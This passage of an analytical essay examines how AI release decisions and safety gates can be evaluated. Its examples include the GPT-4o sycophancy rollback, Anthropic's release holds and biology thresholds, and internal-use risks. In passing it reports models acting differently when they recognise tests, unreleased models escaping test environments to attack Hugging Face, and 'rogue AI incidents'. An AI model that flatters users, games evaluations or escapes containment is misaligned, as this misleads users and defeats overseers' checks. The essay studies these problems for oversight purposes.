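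OpenAI went with the good figures over the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

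The company then changed its approval process. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or a tester's impression. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an extra trial phase for some updates, in which volunteer users would give feedback.

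These changes address the failure, but one case isn't enough to judge how much weight testers' impressions deserve. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The testers' unease about this update was a valuable warning if they had objected to no others, but it carried little information if they had felt uneasy about most of them. To find out, the company would need to check what testers had said about each update before it launched.

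Blocking launches based on impressions will also stop some good updates, and OpenAI won't see those mistakes. It could measure how many faulty models the new process catches by planting faults other than sycophancy in test models, since its new tests target sycophancy directly.

### Learning more from each decision

Staged access lets a company observe some outcomes without exposing everyone to the risks. For example, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it announced a broad release, but only trusted testers would get the strongest cybersecurity capabilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*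 (2026), anyone can use Fable, the version of Anthropic's latest model with strong filters, but organisations must apply for Mythos, the version with looser filters.

Trusted users are a biased sample, however. They can reveal accidents and show whether the model is useful, but they reveal little about deliberate misuse, because a vetted hospital laboratory won't try to build a weapon. A random sample of ordinary users would be more representative, though small samples miss rare harms. If 10,000 people use a model without a serious incident, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 150,000 out of 500 million users would have a serious incident.

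A blind second review shows how much a decision depends on who makes it. The company gives another panel the same evidence without revealing the first panel's decision. If the panels disagree on 4 of 12 models, the evidence or the rule is too vague to settle those cases. Agreement is less informative, because both panels can miss the same problem. A second panel that saw only the good figures for OpenAI's April 2025 update would probably have approved it too, so the evidence must also include the testers' comments.

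A vague worry is easier to check later if reviewers state it as a forecast. Before the decision, each reviewer writes down the probability of a specific event if the company releases the model, such as a withdrawal within 30 days. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the company withdraws the model within that time, a reviewer who said 30% scores 0.49 and one who said 5% scores 0.90. If it doesn't, they score 0.09 and 0.0025.

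One release isn't enough to tell who forecasts better, but several dozen might be. Although the company can never check the forecasts for held models against outcomes, it has more reason to trust them if the same reviewers' forecasts for similar released models proved accurate.

Finally, the company can check whether its tests predicted real incidents by comparing each model's test scores before release with its incident rate per million sessions afterwards. This is difficult when every released model passed the tests. For example, if the company never releases a model that scores above 50 on a risk test, it can't tell from incidents whether a limit of 70 would have been just as safe.

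Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The model could have behaved better than it would in real use, or just answered more briefly. Comparing the audit with similar tasks in ordinary sessions would help show which happened.

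### Anthropic's hold on new releases

In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, in addition to delaying the training of its next one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

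Anthropic should set that standard before it sees the new classifiers' results, and an evaluator needs to know what it is. The standard should also limit false blocks, which Anthropic has accepted before. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses.

If the models eventually come out and nothing goes wrong, that won't show whether the hold was necessary, because the old classifiers might have been good enough. Anthropic can partly check this after the release by running the old classifiers on requests that the new ones refused and having experts judge a sample of the requests that the old ones would have allowed. Suppose the new classifiers refused 1,000 dangerous requests in the first month and the old ones would have allowed 300 of them. The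 hold then kept up to 300 dangerous requests a month from getting an answer while it lasted. The true number could be lower, because some users would have got the same help from another company's model.

### The biology threshold for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has placed its recent models between the two, with some doubt. For Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

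In November the company again decided that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence, which comes from an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths:

- Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
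- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new an idea was and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

The estimated time saved nearly doubled, but the plans remained impractical. Anthropic's decision makes sense if feasibility matters most. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. Without knowing that, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic followed its own rule.

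He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in advance. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' present weaknesses. This could happen after release, when thousands of users try new tools and prompts with a model that has already passed.

A score for the finished plan can also give little warning that a model is improving. Suppose a plan works only if the model gets five independent steps right. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, the whole plan works 8% of the time. At 80% per step, the plan works 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77%. Scoring each step separately would show the improvement earlier. The company could also repeat the exercise on released models every few months, using the best tools then available.

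Mowshowitz's post is a kind of second review. He accepts Anthropic's decision on biology and tentatively accepts its view that the risk from misalignment is low, but he rejects its decision on the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. He knew Anthropic's answers before he gave his own, so his agreement on biology is weaker evidence than a blind reviewer's would be.

### When the model is already in use

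A release gate does not cover harm that a model causes before release, which is possible because companies use their models internally first. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agent tasks and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release the model, so a release gate might never have examined it.

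The attack on Hugging Face, described earlier, came from OpenAI models that were unreleased (Mills, 2026) and in internal testing (Fortune, 2026), so even a perfect release gate could not have prevented it.

OpenAI has published other cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports a total of 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Some may have involved public models, since agents built on those misbehave too. To check, an evaluator needs the exact model version in each case, the date of the incident and the version's release date. If, for example, 12 of the 19 involved unreleased versions, a release gate could have covered at most 7 of them (37%).

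Each gate can prevent only the harm that comes after it:

| Gate before | Harm it could prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the model can run commands | Escapes from the test environment, and anything later | The Hugging Face attack |
| Wide use by staff | Damage to the company's own systems and research | Misuse of its access by a model like Model 2 (hypothetical) |
| General release | Misuse by the public and harm to users | The GPT-4o update |

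Anthropic has used the second kind. According to the essay that Johnson quotes, the company delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That gate would have come too late to prevent an attack that began during testing. To prevent one, the company has to check the test environment before the model runs in it, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside.

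A stricter release gate could also shift risk to models used inside the company. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have much stronger models than they have released, and that these models have been hard to control in tests. Some people in the debates want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

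The evaluator can look for this displacement by comparing the number of internal agent sessions and the rate of incidents per million sessions before and after a hold begins. If the hold leads staff to use the model twice as much, internal incidents could double even though each session is no riskier.

### How much time a held release buys

Holding a model back delays access to a dangerous capability only until people can get it elsewhere. A rival may release a similar model, or someone may publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. The time bought is therefore the shortest of three periods:

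- the length of the hold
- the time until a rival offers the same capability with no better safeguards
- the time until an open-weight model offers it

By Amodei's estimates above, the second period may last only a few months. His upper estimate of the US lead over Chinese developers, 6 to 12 months, is a useful guide to the third period because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If those developers publish each model as soon as it is ready, the open-weight lag is probably no longer than that lead.

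Suppose a rival would match the held model in three months and an open-weight model would match it in nine. A two-month hold delays access to the capability by two months. A one-year hold delays it by three months if the rival's safeguards are weak, and by nine if they are strong. After nine months, anyone who can run the open-weight model has the capability, although the hold may still protect people from faults specific to the held model, such as sycophancy.

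The estimated lag also depends on the starting date. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in October, the lag is six months from release but nine from completion. The nine-month figure is the right one for a hold that starts in January. Holding a model back may also lengthen the lag, because open-weight developers can't study the model's answers or train on them until they have access to it.

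The average lag of open-weight models across general benchmarks could be misleading, because they may catch up in mathematics well before they can find serious flaws in software, or the other way round. An evaluator should take the test that led to the hold, run it on each new open-weight model, and record the date when one first matches the held model's score.

The value of the time depends on who uses it. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, who could look for weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. A good measure of the benefit would be the number of serious software flaws these organisations found with Mythos and fixed before the first comparable open-weight model appeared.

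### What two US bills would let evaluators see

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* reports that President Trump signed an executive order the week before Fable 5's release, asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. It also reports that the government restricted Fable after Anthropic had released it. Anthropic and the government therefore reached different decisions about the same model, and publishing the evidence each had would show whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

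Two proposals in Congress would go further by setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither had become law by 4 December 2026.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it would control | The release of an advanced model, which would need approval first | Dangerous models, which the government could block, and the speed at which capabilities grow, which it could limit |
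| Other main powers | Government evaluations | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable for harm to others from a model's unintended actions |
| Data it could create | The evidence, decision and date for each proposed release | Observations of models in internal use, and legal claims after harm |

The MONITOR Act could create a cleaner record of decisions. If the regulator kept every application, including refused ones, researchers could repeat reviews blind, compare forecasts with outcomes and measure how long decisions took. But they wouldn't learn what the refused models would have done if released. The record would also leave out harm during internal use unless companies had to report it in their applications.

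Evaluators inside companies could fill part of that gap by watching how staff use models that never reach the public. If a held model caused no trouble in a year of heavy internal use, that would be some evidence that the hold was too strict, though employees are less likely than outsiders to misuse a model. Legal claims are a less complete source because they cover only harm that somebody notices and can trace to a model, and companies may settle them in private. Liability could also discourage companies from recording near-misses, since those records might later be used in court.

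Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, or around July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Before then, the regulator could collect a baseline by asking companies to report incidents in a standard form from the day the law passed, with separate counts for released and unreleased models.
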